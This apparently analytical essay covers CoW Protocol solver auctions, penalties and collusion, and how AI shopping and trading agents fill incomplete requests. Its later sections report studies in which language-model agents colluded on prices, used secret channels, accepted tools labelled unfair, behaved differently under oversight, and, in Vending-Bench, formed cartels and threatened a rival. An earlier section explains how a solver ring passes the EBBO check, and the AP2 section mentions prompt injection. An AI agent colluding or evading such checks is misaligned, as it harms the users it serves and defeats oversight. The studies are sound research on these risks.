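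CoW is still likely to detect some of a solver's repeated small shortfalls. If it has an independent 2 per cent chance of catching each one, it has an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one in the first 100. The solver's penalty then depends largely on whether CoW pursues the others. Under the EBBO rule, the three-month limit would rule out penalties for most of a year's shortfalls. CoW's rules also allow slashing for systematic violations, but they set no scale of penalties. One participant in the *CIP-11* discussion had proposed such a scale, with fines that rise if a solver is consistently off by, say, $5.

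Heavier fines would also hit honest solvers, whose results vary with market prices. Another participant estimated that if CoW had charged for each losing settlement separately, instead of netting gains against losses across trades, 1inch's solver alone would have owed more than $350,000 for June 2022, even without a multiplier. A fine of 50 times each shortfall would therefore need a very reliable way to tell cheating from bad luck.

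### Who puts up the bond?

A full bond consists of $500,000 in dollar tokens and 1.5 million COW. CoW DAO's *CIP-7* valued the total at about $1 million in 2022. Few new solvers can afford that, so CoW DAO runs a shared bonding pool, which it partly funds, and vouches for solvers that pass its vetting. A solver in this pool can gain control over how it submits its trades by posting a smaller bond of its own, which starts at $50,000 and 500,000 COW and must double within a year.

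The shared pool makes entry cheaper but weakens the deterrent. If a member steals and disappears, the pool bears most of the loss. The thief loses its future income and any bond or withheld rewards of its own. CoW limits this risk by holding the submission keys of members that haven't posted the smaller bond.

*CIP-7* lets CoW suspend every solver in a pool if it suspects one of them, so honest members bear some of the risk too. A large theft could therefore remove many competitors at once, until a vote refills the pool.

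*CIP-Draft* (harisang and notsoformal, May 2026) proposed that members pay 10 per cent of their rewards as a fee and lock up another 20 per cent towards their own bond. The solver team Flash & Sector Finance replied that a full bond now costs about $750,000 and that even a top solver would need 16 years to save it at that rate, which implies rewards of about $234,000 a year. The team warned that the deductions would drive out small solvers and leave a few well-funded ones. CoW's documentation still gave the older bond sizes in September.

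A bond that discourages theft can thus make collusion easier, by keeping out independent solvers that would outbid a ring.

### The judge

Punishment in the third layer depends on CoW DAO. Its core team detects violations, chooses the block, calculates the shortfall and suspends solvers, and its token holders decide on slashing. In the surplus-shifting cases, the team investigated trades that had benefited pools it had designed. It published the problem and obtained refunds, but solvers and users have no independent court to appeal to.

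*CIP-11* allows punishment for any intentional harm, so a solver can't escape just because its trick is new. This discretion also lets CoW treat an accident like GlueX's leniently, but it makes penalties hard to predict. During the debate on *CIP-52*, delegates asked who would pay if a loss exceeded what the solver could cover, which the rule leaves to each vote.

Votes to slash solvers are rare. DefiLlama lists 23 CoW proposals from April 2025 to May 2026, and none is to slash a solver. That could mean the threat of slashing deters violations or that solvers repay when asked. The list doesn't show how many violations went unnoticed or weren't pursued.

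### Why a ring can pass every test

Suppose the EBBO route for the $50,000 order would pay $49,870. If solver A is the only bidder and delivers $49,800, the test shows a $70 shortfall, which the seller gets back.

Suppose that A, B and C agree never to bid more than $49,871 on this order. A wins with a bid of $49,871 and delivers that amount. The contract accepts the payment because it is above the limit, and the auction software accepts it because it matches the bid. The fairness filter flags nothing, since it can only compare bids that solvers made. The EBBO test shows no shortfall because the seller received $1 more than the reference.

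The seller would have received $49,900 with honest bidding in an open auction, so the ring costs the seller $29. The test limits the damage, since the ring could otherwise have paid as little as $49,500, but $29 is still nearly 6 basis points of the order. A ring that took the same share of CoW's April volume of $4.0 billion would cost users about $2.3 million a month without ever violating the reference price.

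How much a ring of colluding solvers can take depends on how far the reference price falls below the competitive price. For trades between ether and dollars, Bachu and colleagues estimated that solvers improved on ordinary routing by only 4 to 5 basis points, so a ring could take little if the reference were good. In the cbBTC trade, a ring could have paid 12.5 per cent less than Uniswap and still passed the check against the reference.

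CoW's list of offences doesn't mention agreements between solvers to bid less. Token holders could punish such an agreement as intentional harm, but they would first need evidence, which a test comparing one trade with one reference route can't provide. The published rule may also help solvers collude, because it gives them all the same floor to aim for without their having to discuss it.

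## Handing an incomplete request to an AI agent

CoW's rules and penalties protect the terms stated in an order. The seller in the running example specified a sale of 20 tokens for at least $49,500 by a deadline. People rarely give an AI agent such complete instructions, so the agent has to fill in the rest. Solvers then compete to fill the order the agent wrote, which may not be what the person wanted.

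### A $480 ticket with no refund

Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a flight to Lisbon on Friday for under $500. The agent turns this into an order and puts it up for auction.

| What the traveller wants | Field in the order |
|---|---|
| To be in Lisbon on Friday | Destination and date |
| To avoid overpaying | At most $500, and the lowest price wins |
| To get the money back if the meeting moves | none |
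| To avoid a night in an airport | none |

One solver offers a non-refundable ticket for $480, and another offers a fully refundable one for $495. The $480 ticket wins the auction. But the traveller has a 10 per cent chance of cancelling, so the refundable ticket would have cost $445.50 on average (90 per cent of $495), which is $34.50 less. The refundable ticket is the better buy for anyone whose chance of cancelling is above about 3 per cent.

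The missing field also creates a profit. If the non-refundable ticket costs the solver $460 and the refundable one would cost $488, the winner earns $20, while its rival would have earned $7. More competition would shrink that profit without making the ticket refundable. If it pushed the non-refundable price down to $461, no solver could match that price with a refundable ticket, and the traveller would still be worse off than with the $495 ticket. A solver that includes anything costly that the order doesn't mention has to bid a higher price, so it loses.

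The agent could fix this case by giving refundable offers a credit of $49.50, the refund's value to this traveller. The refundable ticket would then win. But a solver might next offer a "refundable" ticket that pays out in vouchers or keeps a $150 fee. Each new field needs a definition and a weight, and solvers have a reason to look for what the definition leaves out.

No solver cheated here. The solver with the $480 ticket meets Xia and colleagues' definition of a faithful solver, which is one whose transactions satisfy every constraint in the intent. The definition takes the constraints as given, so a solver can be faithful even if the agent made a mistake when writing them. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that language models may turn a request into ambiguous or contradictory constraints.

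### Incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares the goal people give an AI system to an incomplete contract. Economists have long studied why contracts leave things out. The parties can't foresee every event, writing more terms takes time, and courts can't verify some of the terms the parties would like to include.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems need some way to draw on the outside knowledge people use to fill gaps in their instructions. One of their examples is a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path and the reward doesn't account for vases, the robot knocks it over. A human worker hired on the same terms would walk around it, because law and custom fill the gap. The worker knows roughly what the employer would say about a broken vase, and what a court or the next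 employer would think.

Language models have learned a good deal about custom. Most would guess that a business traveller might want a flexible ticket, so they suit the job better than the robot does. But the auction ranks bids only by the fields in the order, so the agent's knowledge of custom helps the traveller only if the agent writes it into the order or uses it to choose among the offers.

### Paying for what is measured

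*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains why a stronger reward can make results worse. When someone has several tasks and the employer can measure only one, paying more for that task draws effort away from the others. In the paper's best-known example, teachers paid by test scores may neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking.

A small version of the model shows how this works. A solver puts effort p into a low price, which the auction measures, and effort t into good terms, which it doesn't. Its cost is

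p²/2 + t²/2 + pt/2,

where the last part means that work on one task makes the other harder. The auction pays w for each unit of p. The solver also gains 1 for each unit of t, because satisfied customers come back. Its best choice is

p = (w − ½) ÷ ¾ and t = (1 − w/2) ÷ ¾.

| Reward for price (w) | Effort on price | Effort on terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

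Doubling the reward for price from 1 to 2 triples the effort on price and eliminates the effort on terms. This happens because the two tasks compete for the same effort. Without the pt/2 part, the solver would put the same effort into terms however much the auction paid for price. Holmström and Milgrom show that when tasks compete, a fixed wage with no bonus can be the best contract.

When an auction awards everything to the agent with the best price, agents have a very strong incentive to do well on that one measure. This suits the sale of 20 tokens, because one dollar token is much like another and the seller cares about little besides the payout. It suits flights less well, and it would be a poor way to choose a builder or a doctor.

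### Conditions that can and can't be checked

Adding fields to a request helps only if someone can check them. Chitra and colleagues contrast a price-variation limit with a maximum-output order, and the same distinction applies to purchases of all kinds.

| Condition | Who can check it | When |
|---|---|---|
| At least $49,500 arrived | The settlement contract | Before the trade completes |
| The ticket costs at most $500 | The payment provider | Before payment |
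| A cash refund is available for 30 days | Anyone who has the seller's signed terms | Before payment or in a dispute |
| This was the best of five recorded offers | Anyone who has the records | Afterwards |
| This was the best offer available anywhere | Nobody | |
| The ticket suits the traveller | Only the traveller | Perhaps weeks later |

Nobody can confirm that an offer was the best anywhere, but a single better offer at the same moment proves that it was not. The EBBO test looks for a better offer among routes through public pools.

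Xia and colleagues count solver faithfulness among the goals that protocol rules alone can't enforce. They are right about the best available price but too pessimistic about the limit price, which CoW's settlement contract enforces.

An agent can often replace an uncheckable condition with a weaker one that someone can check. "The best price anywhere" might become "the best of five offers from these sellers, all received within a minute". The user then has to trust whoever picked the five sellers.

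### Signed mandates and spending limits

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since passed its standardisation to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an agent proves its authority to buy with mandates, which are signed digital statements. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. If the user won't be present for the purchase, it works like this:

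1. The agent drafts open mandates, which list the conditions a purchase must meet.
2. An ordinary screen with no language model behind it shows these to the user, who approves them, for instance with a fingerprint.
3. The agent shops. The merchant signs a checkout with the final items and price.
4. The agent uses its own key to sign closed mandates for that one checkout.
5. Conventional software at the merchant and the payment provider checks the closed mandates against the open ones, and refuses the purchase if any condition fails.

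The design treats every language model as a possible attacker, on the assumption that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page overrides an agent's instructions. An agent tricked this way still can't exceed the signed limits.

The limits cover money much better than quality. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines eight conditions for payments, including an amount range, a total budget, permitted payees and payment methods, a date range and a limit on repeat purchases. It defines only two for the checkout: a list of permitted merchants and a list of acceptable items with quantities. In one of its examples, a user asks for two concert tickets for at most $1,000 and adds, "make sure we're close to the main stage". None of the conditions can directly express that seating preference. The agent would have to list acceptable seats by item number, and those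 numbers may not exist until the tickets go on sale.

Refunds have the same problem. In AP2's sample checkout, the merchant signs a 30-day return policy, so a record of the terms would exist in a dispute. But no defined condition lets the traveller require such a policy. If the airline gives its refundable fare a separate item number, the agent can list only that fare. Otherwise someone has to define a new condition, which AP2 allows. Merchants whose software doesn't recognise the condition must treat it as failed, and can then ask the user to approve the purchase personally. This is safe, but the traveller can't leave the purchase to the agent until many merchants support the condition.

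The mandates also do not ensure a good price. If the traveller signs a limit of $500 and the agent pays $500 for a ticket that costs $480 elsewhere, every check passes. AP2 acknowledges this in its discussion of manipulated agents, where the stated aim is only to bound the worst case. The limit caps the loss without preventing it, as slippage tolerance does on a token trade.

In a dispute, the mandates show what the user approved and what each party saw. This helps a traveller whose agent bought a ticket to the wrong city, but it could hurt the traveller with the non-refundable ticket, because the airline can produce a signed record that the purchase met every condition. AP2 does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants.

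### Do language-model agents bid well for the person they serve?

An agent that knows exactly what its user wants may still pursue it badly. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) analysed 21,990 short plans that language models wrote before acting in simulated auctions. Most came from second-price auctions with three bidders, each with a private value between $0 and $49. Bidding the full value is always the best strategy in a second-price auction, but four models from 2024 and early 2025 all bid too little on average.

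| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed second-price | Same, ascending auction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

The most common plan in the second-price auction was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which is a mistake under that rule, though it makes sense in a first-price auction. GPT-4o planned to shade its bid in 66 per cent of first-price auctions and 68 per cent of second-price ones, so it barely responded to the payment rule. The ascending auction worked better, probably because the model only has to decide at each price whether to stay in.

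If an agent bids $36.70 for something worth $40 to its user, it loses to a rival's $38 bid and gives up a $2 gain. Agent-solvers that underbid like this would also cost users money, even when CoW's rewards give them no reason to do so. Several agent-solvers built on the same model might all underbid in the same way without any agreement.

The size of the models' bidding errors varied with the wording of their instructions. Zhu and colleagues cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95 by telling the models that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay. Laying out the possible outcomes cut it to $1.29. Both improvements narrowly miss the usual 5 per cent significance threshold after correcting for all twenty prompts tested. Telling the models to be risk-averse raised the error to $4.71, so a user who asks an agent to be careful with their money could get worse bids.

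Newer models mostly solve this problem. Under the standard wording, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of only 3 cents. But when the instructions described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70. In many of these plans, it correctly derived the best strategy for a first-price auction, but the auction used different rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose to $2.24, and the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. Stronger models have come out since, but a venue that rewrites its documentation should still test how agents respond.

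Bargaining adds the problem of finding a good deal. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had pairs of agents divide two goods, A and B, with 100 units of each. One user valued each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and the other had the reverse preferences. If each user got all of their preferred good, both would receive a value of 200. An even split of both goods would give each user only 150, or 75 per cent of the best outcome.

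In tests of two Llama models, with 30 trials per condition, deals achieved 75 to 84 per cent of the best total. The smaller model did little better than an even split. A formal sequence of offers and replies raised the larger model's result from 76 to 84 per cent, but the smaller model's only from 75 to 76. Every pair reached a deal when using this sequence, though most also reached one without it.

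Albayaydh and Zhao also ran a second-price auction. With both models, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. The larger model bid its exact value of 90 in all 30 trials. The smaller one did so once, and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100. Checking only who won would have missed this difference, even though a bidder who offers 100 risks paying more than the item is worth. Both models are small, old and from one developer, and a third task, on dividing up work, failed in 23 of 24 attempts. The results therefore support the need to test agents more strongly than they support the conclusion that today's agents bargain badly.

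*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, simulates a market with synthetic customers and businesses. Customers' agents search for businesses, question them, negotiate and pay. The best models came close to the greatest possible benefit, but only when the search worked ideally, and results got much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. If current agents still do this, solvers have good reason to prioritise fast replies over good offers.

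In the auction and bargaining experiments, each agent's instructions included its user's exact values. A real agent also has to infer these values from a request like the one for the Lisbon flight, so it could do worse than these results suggest.

### When one company runs everything

AP2 allows a single company to play every role in a purchase. The same company could supply the user's agent, run the marketplace and own one of the solvers.

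Suppose the seller of the 20 tokens tells such a company's agent to sell them today at a fair price. As in the first section, solver A could deliver $49,950, B $49,900 and C $49,700. The company owns A. Its agent sets a limit of $49,000, and its marketplace runs a second-price auction but invites only A and C. A wins and delivers C's bid of $49,700, which is $200 less than the seller would have received if B had been included. The collusion between A and B cost the seller the same amount, but here no solver has agreed to anything, and the trade is $700 above the signed limit.

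*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies two ideas from economics to this kind of delegation. Adverse selection means that an agent knows something about itself that its employer doesn't. In this example, the seller doesn't know that the company owns A. Moral hazard means that the employer can't see what the agent does. Here, the seller can't see that the marketplace left out B. The paper is mainly about AI agents that secretly pursue goals of their own. The conflict in this example is simpler, because an agent can cause the entire loss by faithfully following its supplier's instructions.

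The company also learns things that an outside solver wouldn't. A traveller who mentions a wedding on Saturday has revealed that they are willing to pay for Friday's flight. If the agent passes this on to the company's own solver, that solver can bid just under $500 whenever it expects little competition.

Separating the roles would help, but a company that runs the whole process can fix problems faster and can't blame anyone else for them. Separate ownership also doesn't guarantee that an agent will be loyal to the user, because an independent agent may take commissions from sellers, much as stockbrokers take payment for order flow.

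### The duty of best execution

Stockbrokers' customers can't check whether they got the best price either. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, therefore requires brokers to use reasonable diligence to find the best market for an order, so that the customer's price is as favourable as possible under prevailing conditions. Brokers that don't review each order must compare the quality of different venues at least every quarter. European law requires firms to take "all sufficient steps" to get the best possible result.

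These rules regulate how a broker searches for a price, because an inspector can't establish that the price was the best anywhere. The inspector can ask which venues the broker compared, how often it reviewed them and whether a payment influenced its choice. Robinhood's customers still got worse prices, but the duty gave the SEC grounds to act.

A brokerage that offers an AI agent presumably still owes this duty on stock trades. The supplier of a shopping assistant or a crypto wallet generally doesn't owe its users anything so specific. A similar duty could require the supplier to record which sellers the agent asked, disclose which of them the supplier owns, and explain why the agent left others out. This duty would be harder to apply to flights than to shares, because tickets often differ in their terms and there is no single public quote to compare them with.

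### Asking, comparing and auditing

The simplest remedy is to ask the user. Suppose half of the people who request that flight have a 10 per cent chance of cancelling and the rest have none. One question about refunds saves the first group $34.50 each, or $17.25 on average across everyone asked, which is worth a few seconds of most people's time. On a $20 purchase with the same proportions, the question would save about 70 cents, and many people would rather the agent guessed.

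The agent also has to ask about the right issue. When the user will be absent, AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it expects to buy and get approval. The traveller would approve "A flight to Lisbon on Friday for under $500" even though it doesn't mention refunds. People also approve things they shouldn't. Before the $50 million swap on Aave, the trader ticked a box accepting a possible total loss.

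Comparing offers reduces dependence on any one seller. If sellers quote independently and their prices for the same ticket are spread evenly between $480 and $520, the lowest of n offers averages $480 + $40 ÷ (n + 1).

| Offers | Average lowest price |
|---|---|
| 1 | $500.00 |
| 3 | $490.00 |
| 9 | $484.00 |
| 10 | $483.64 |

The first few offers are worth the most, and the tenth saves only 36 cents. Each request also takes time and reveals the upcoming order to another firm. For a large token sale, this leak could cost more than the extra offer gains.

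The agent can only compare offers if it waits for them. Agents in *Magentic Marketplace* preferred first offers, so it would be safer for conventional software to collect all the offers and show them to the agent in random order. The agent could also show the traveller the best two, a non-refundable one at $480 and a refundable one at $495. Someone who never thought to mention refunds can still choose between those.

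An auditor can determine whether the agent picked the best offer it received, judged by the fields in the order. To find out what the agent failed to look for, the auditor has to send the same request through other agents and compare the results. This takes many purchases, because prices also vary for other reasons. If the difference between two agents' prices on the same request has a standard deviation of $30, an auditor would need about 280 paired purchases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an agent that costs its users an extra $5 each time. At $480 a ticket, that is far too expensive for one traveller, but a regulator or consumer group could afford it, especially if it collected binding quotes instead of buying tickets.

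Reading an agent's explanations takes less work than testing its behaviour, but is less reliable. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the amounts models stated in their plans matched their bids almost exactly. But the instructions that improved the bids didn't make the models more likely to state the payment rule correctly, and a prompt to consider the worst case changed what they wrote without measurably improving their bids. An auditor should therefore judge an agent by its bids and purchases, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the underlying model, since Albayaydh and Zhao found that two models from one developer bid very differently under identical rules.

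## Why competing agents collude, and experiments in which they did

A supplier can test whether its agent bids well against honest rivals, but an agent told to make money may earn more by getting those rivals to hold back. The order used earlier to explain CoW's rewards shows how much it could gain. Solver A can deliver $10 more than the limit price, solver B $8 more and solver C $5 more. In an open auction A has to beat B, so the seller gets $8 of the surplus and A keeps $2.

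### What a ring takes from one order

If B stays out, A only has to beat C. It wins with an offer just above $5 and keeps almost $5 itself.

| Who stays out | Seller's surplus | A keeps, before sharing | Ring's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $8 | $2 | |
| B | $5 | $5 | $3 |
| B and C | $0 | $10 | $8 |

A and B can split the extra $3 through a side payment, money that passes between bidders outside the auction. B would have earned nothing on this order, so any payment leaves it better off, and A gains if it pays less than $3. The seller loses what they gain. If C also agrees not to bid, the gain grows by another $5, but C's absence is worth nothing to A while B is still bidding.

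Instead of paying B in cash, A can stay out of a later auction that B is well placed to win, which leaves no payment to trace.

Under CoW's reward formula, the score that the auction would have reached without A falls from $18 to $15 when B is gone. A can then bid its full $10 and collect a reward of $5 instead of $2. The extra $3 comes from CoW, and the seller loses nothing. If C also joins the ring, the seller loses this protection, because A's reward reaches its $5 cap however little A offers. A can then leave the seller almost none of the surplus, keep $10 from the trade and still collect $5 from CoW.

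CoW's weekly pool pays for serious losing bids, so B would give up about $1 on this order by staying out. But it could keep about 75 cents of that by bidding just under $5, which wouldn't interfere with A and would look like an ordinary losing bid.

### When cheating on the ring pays

In an open auction, B can't profit by breaking the deal, because A sees the higher bid and tops it. B can't profit in a sealed second-price auction either, because A can safely bid its full $10 and deliver only what C offered. But in a sealed first-price auction, A has to bid close to $5 to gain anything from the deal, so B can bid $5.10 and keep $2.90. First-price and Dutch auctions therefore make rings less stable.

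In those formats, the ring lasts only if its members care enough about future auctions. Let δ be the value of the next auction as a fraction of the present one, and suppose A pays B an amount x after each auction. B can expect x ÷ (1 − δ) in total if it keeps to the deal, or about $3 once if it cheats. A could also cheat, by withholding the payment. That saves x now but costs A the remaining $3 − x in every later auction. Both keep to the deal if

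δ ≥ 1 − x/3 and δ ≥ x/3.

An even split of $1.50 each requires the least patience: δ must be at least 0.5. If A paid B only 30 cents, δ would have to be at least 0.9.

The same reasoning works for a larger ring. Suppose n equally able solvers earn π on each order and share it equally. A member that keeps to the deal gets π/n in every auction, worth π ÷ (n(1 − δ)) in total. A cheat takes nearly all of π once. The ring then breaks down, and competition between equally able solvers leaves them all with no profit. The ring lasts if

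π ÷ (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

If the others notice the cheating only after k auctions, the cheat collects π in each of them, for a total of π(1 − δ^k) ÷ (1 − δ). The condition becomes

δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Solvers that take turns winning need a little more patience than solvers that share each profit, because the solver that has just won must wait longest for its next turn. For two solvers that alternate, the condition is δ + δ² ≥ 1, so δ must be at least 0.62, compared with 0.5 when they share.

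### Why fast auctions make patience easy

CoW settled nearly 9,800 trades a day in April, or about one every nine seconds. If each trade is an auction and the interest rate is 10 per cent a year, δ is about 0.99999997. The table shows how long cheating would have to go unnoticed to be profitable. In the last column, there is no interest, but there is a 1 per cent chance each day that the ring ends for some other reason, such as a rule change or a strong new rival.

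| Members | Smallest δ if others notice at once | Time unnoticed, 10% interest | Time unnoticed, 1% daily chance of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 7.3 years | 69 days |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4.3 years | 40 days |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.3 years | 22 days |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.1 years | 10 days |

Interest rates hardly matter here. Collusion among three agents that expect it to last a few months would survive even if they took a month to notice cheating.

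Agents have more reason to cheat on unusually large orders, but even those may not be large enough to make cheating profitable. If profit grows with order size and the others notice the cheating at once, an agent gains by cheating on an order M times the average only if M(n − 1) is greater than δ ÷ (1 − δ). For a ring of three with the 1 per cent daily risk, the order would have to be almost 500,000 times the average. The $50.4 million swap through Aave was only about 3,700 times CoW's average trade.

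The ledger shows which solver filled each order, so the ring can identify within seconds a member that outbids it under its own name. That member could use a second identity, but the venue would have to approve that one too. Approval lists and large bonds therefore help the ring by exposing cheats and keeping out newcomers. A newcomer that could offer the seller $7 would cut the gain from B's absence from $3 to $1.

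A ring can last when the condition holds, but one won't necessarily form. Patient solvers can also keep competing honestly forever, since no solver gains by holding back alone. To form a ring, they need a way to settle who holds back and by how much, either by talking or by learning from one another's bids.

### Can an auction be proof against side payments?

*Toward a General Model for Proposer Selection Mechanism Design*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, argues that no auction can both force bidders to compete and be proof against collusion. The post is about auctions for the right to assemble blocks, but the argument also applies to solvers.

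It defines an auction as ensuring competition if several bidders together pay more than a lone bidder would have to, and as collusion-proof if no outside agreement could make the bidders better off. An auction that ensures competition can't be collusion-proof, because all the bidders except the most capable one can agree to stay out, let that bidder pay the lone bidder's price, and share the savings. In the example above, competition gives the seller $8 and a lone bidder would have to pay almost nothing, so the bidders would have about $8 to share.

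The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions. It shows that bidders can gain by colluding, but not that they can sustain the agreement. Replies to the post raised this problem. A cartel can't tell who placed a higher bid at the last moment, and outsiders can enter whenever the price is attractive enough.

The post's author answered with a repeated auction in which three bidders can earn $30, $20 and $10 from the same right. If they compete, the first bids just over $20 and keeps about $10. Under the agreement it bids $1, the others bid nothing, and it pays each of them after every auction. If it ever loses, the payments stop for good. (The post puts these payments at $1 each in one place and $9 in total in another.)

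The author argues that the second bidder won't cheat because it would lose its future payments, but leaves out the immediate gain from cheating. By bidding just over $1, the bidder would win a right worth $20 and make about $19. If it is paid $1 per auction, it keeps to the agreement only if 1 ÷ (1 − δ) is at least 19, which means δ must be at least 0.947. If it is paid $5, the minimum is 0.74. When auctions are a few seconds apart, δ is easily above both minimums, so the author's conclusion still holds.

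Entry is a more serious problem. The author suggests offering every newcomer $1 per auction to join. But the leader gains only $19 from the agreement, so paying 19 members would leave it no better off than competing. The offer would also attract people who had no interest in the right being auctioned, and some of them might join under several names. The ring could refuse newcomers too weak to threaten it, if it could identify them.

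Users still have some protection under the theorem, because an auction can raise the price that a lone bidder has to pay. If a reference-price test guaranteed the seller a surplus of $7, all three solvers together could take only $1 from the seller. The post suggests a similar rule for block auctions, under which the winner would owe a fixed share of the block's reward however little anyone bid.

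The author argues that blockchains don't already have such cartels because visible collusion would lower the value of the token in which miners earn their income. This explanation is less useful for solvers, because they can take their profits in ether or dollar tokens, and the main stake they need in CoW's token is the part of their bond that they post in it.

### Pricing programs that learned to punish

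Much of the current research builds on *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). It had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program used Q-learning, which keeps a score for every action in every situation and gradually favours higher-scoring actions. The programs chose from 15 prices, based only on the previous round's prices. They had no information about demand and couldn't communicate.

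Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

profit gain = (actual − competitive) ÷ (monopoly − competitive).

The programs reached 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. To test what held prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own in the next round, and both then returned to the old price over several rounds. This is tacit collusion, since each program kept its price high because a cut would bring punishment.

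Learning to do this took about 850,000 rounds on average. That is over 2,000 years at one price change a day, and about three months at CoW's pace. But costs and rivals would have to stay roughly the same throughout, and they don't in token trading.

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 in charge of both sellers in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and profits, wrote notes for later use and set its next price. The agents couldn't send messages and their instructions didn't mention collusion, but prices still rose above the competitive level.

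How far prices rose depended on the wording of the prompt. One prompt told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and another reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones. In their notes, agents often wrote about the risk of starting a price war. Fish and colleagues report similar results for auctions, which makes their study more relevant to solvers than Calvano's. Whether punishment keeps these prices high has to be tested separately.

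### What happens when agents can talk

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the effect of messages. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post offers, and a trade happens when a buyer's offer meets a seller's. Language-model agents played the sellers and could message each other in some runs but not in others. They were more likely to collude when they could send messages. Their tendency to collude also varied between models and changed when they were under oversight or when an authority figure pressed them to act urgently.

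A forum post, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, looked at more models in a similar market. Each game had three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. The instructions told every agent to maximise its profit and explained how to send messages, but not what the messages were for. Another model, o3, read the records and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The table shows, for some of the 13 models, how often games scored at least 7.

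| Model | Games scoring 7 or more |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% |
| o3 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 23% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 19% |

Sellers agreed on minimum prices and took turns winning. One Grok 4 agent told another seller to sit out a round in which it couldn't trade profitably. Sitting out in this way is very close to B's part in the ring above.

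The percentages reflect what the agents wrote more than harm to buyers, because the judge read the messages and the post doesn't compare prices with those in a market that had no channel. The judge was also one of the models under test. The instructions described each agent as purely an execution algorithm, with risk checks handled elsewhere, which may have made it less likely to consider the law.

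Some agents were still scored as colluding when they couldn't message others in the same role, but many of these cases look like ordinary bargaining. Trades cleared halfway between the seller's asking price and the buyer's bid. In one case, a seller proposed asking $11 while the buyer bid $59, so that they would trade at $35. This shut out rivals, who couldn't match such extreme offers, but the buyer had agreed to the price.

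### Would an agent accept an unfair advantage?

In the experiments above, agents had a market or a message channel and decided for themselves how to use it. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, instead offered agents tools for colluding and told them explicitly that the tools were unfair to the other players. The tools were a secret message channel and a stream of secret hints on how to play. An agent that accepted a tool then chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

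The tests used two games for four players. Liar's Bar is a bluffing game in which players put cards face down and make claims about them, which the next player can challenge. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing unless somebody cleans a polluted river.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer, but their refusals depended on the wording. When the offer didn't mention unfairness, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58 per cent of the time and the hints 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel 100 per cent of the time and the hints 49 per cent. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the unfair offer and accepted the neutral one. A firm that sells a shared "market intelligence" service to solvers would probably describe it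 in neutral words.

Only 3 per cent of the alliances that GPT-4.1 sought went ahead. It accepted the hints every time, but in 97 per cent of cases it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and Claude refused. Each agent in this setup could invite only one partner, whereas a solver whose first choice refused could ask another.

The study has some weaknesses as evidence about markets. Most of the models also accepted tools open to every player, so they may take whatever a game offers them. Bluffing and forming alliances are normal in many games, and neither game involves prices. Zeng and Rudzicz measured the effects on play only with four small models. In those tests, the allies did coordinate against the others and pulled ahead.

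### Cartels among simulated vending machines

Andon Labs has run a longer test on the most recent models, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final account balance. In the Arena version, several agents run machines in the same place and can email each other. Customers almost always buy from the cheapest machine, so an agent can win most of the market with a small price cut.

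*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, May 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all formed price cartels, and that Opus 4.8 did so less often. In one run, Opus 4.8 agreed to fix prices and raised its main drinks' prices by about 34 per cent. It also threatened a rival with a price war, pointing out that it and its ally had much larger reserves. The repeated-auction condition depends on such threats, and the agent made this one without being instructed to.

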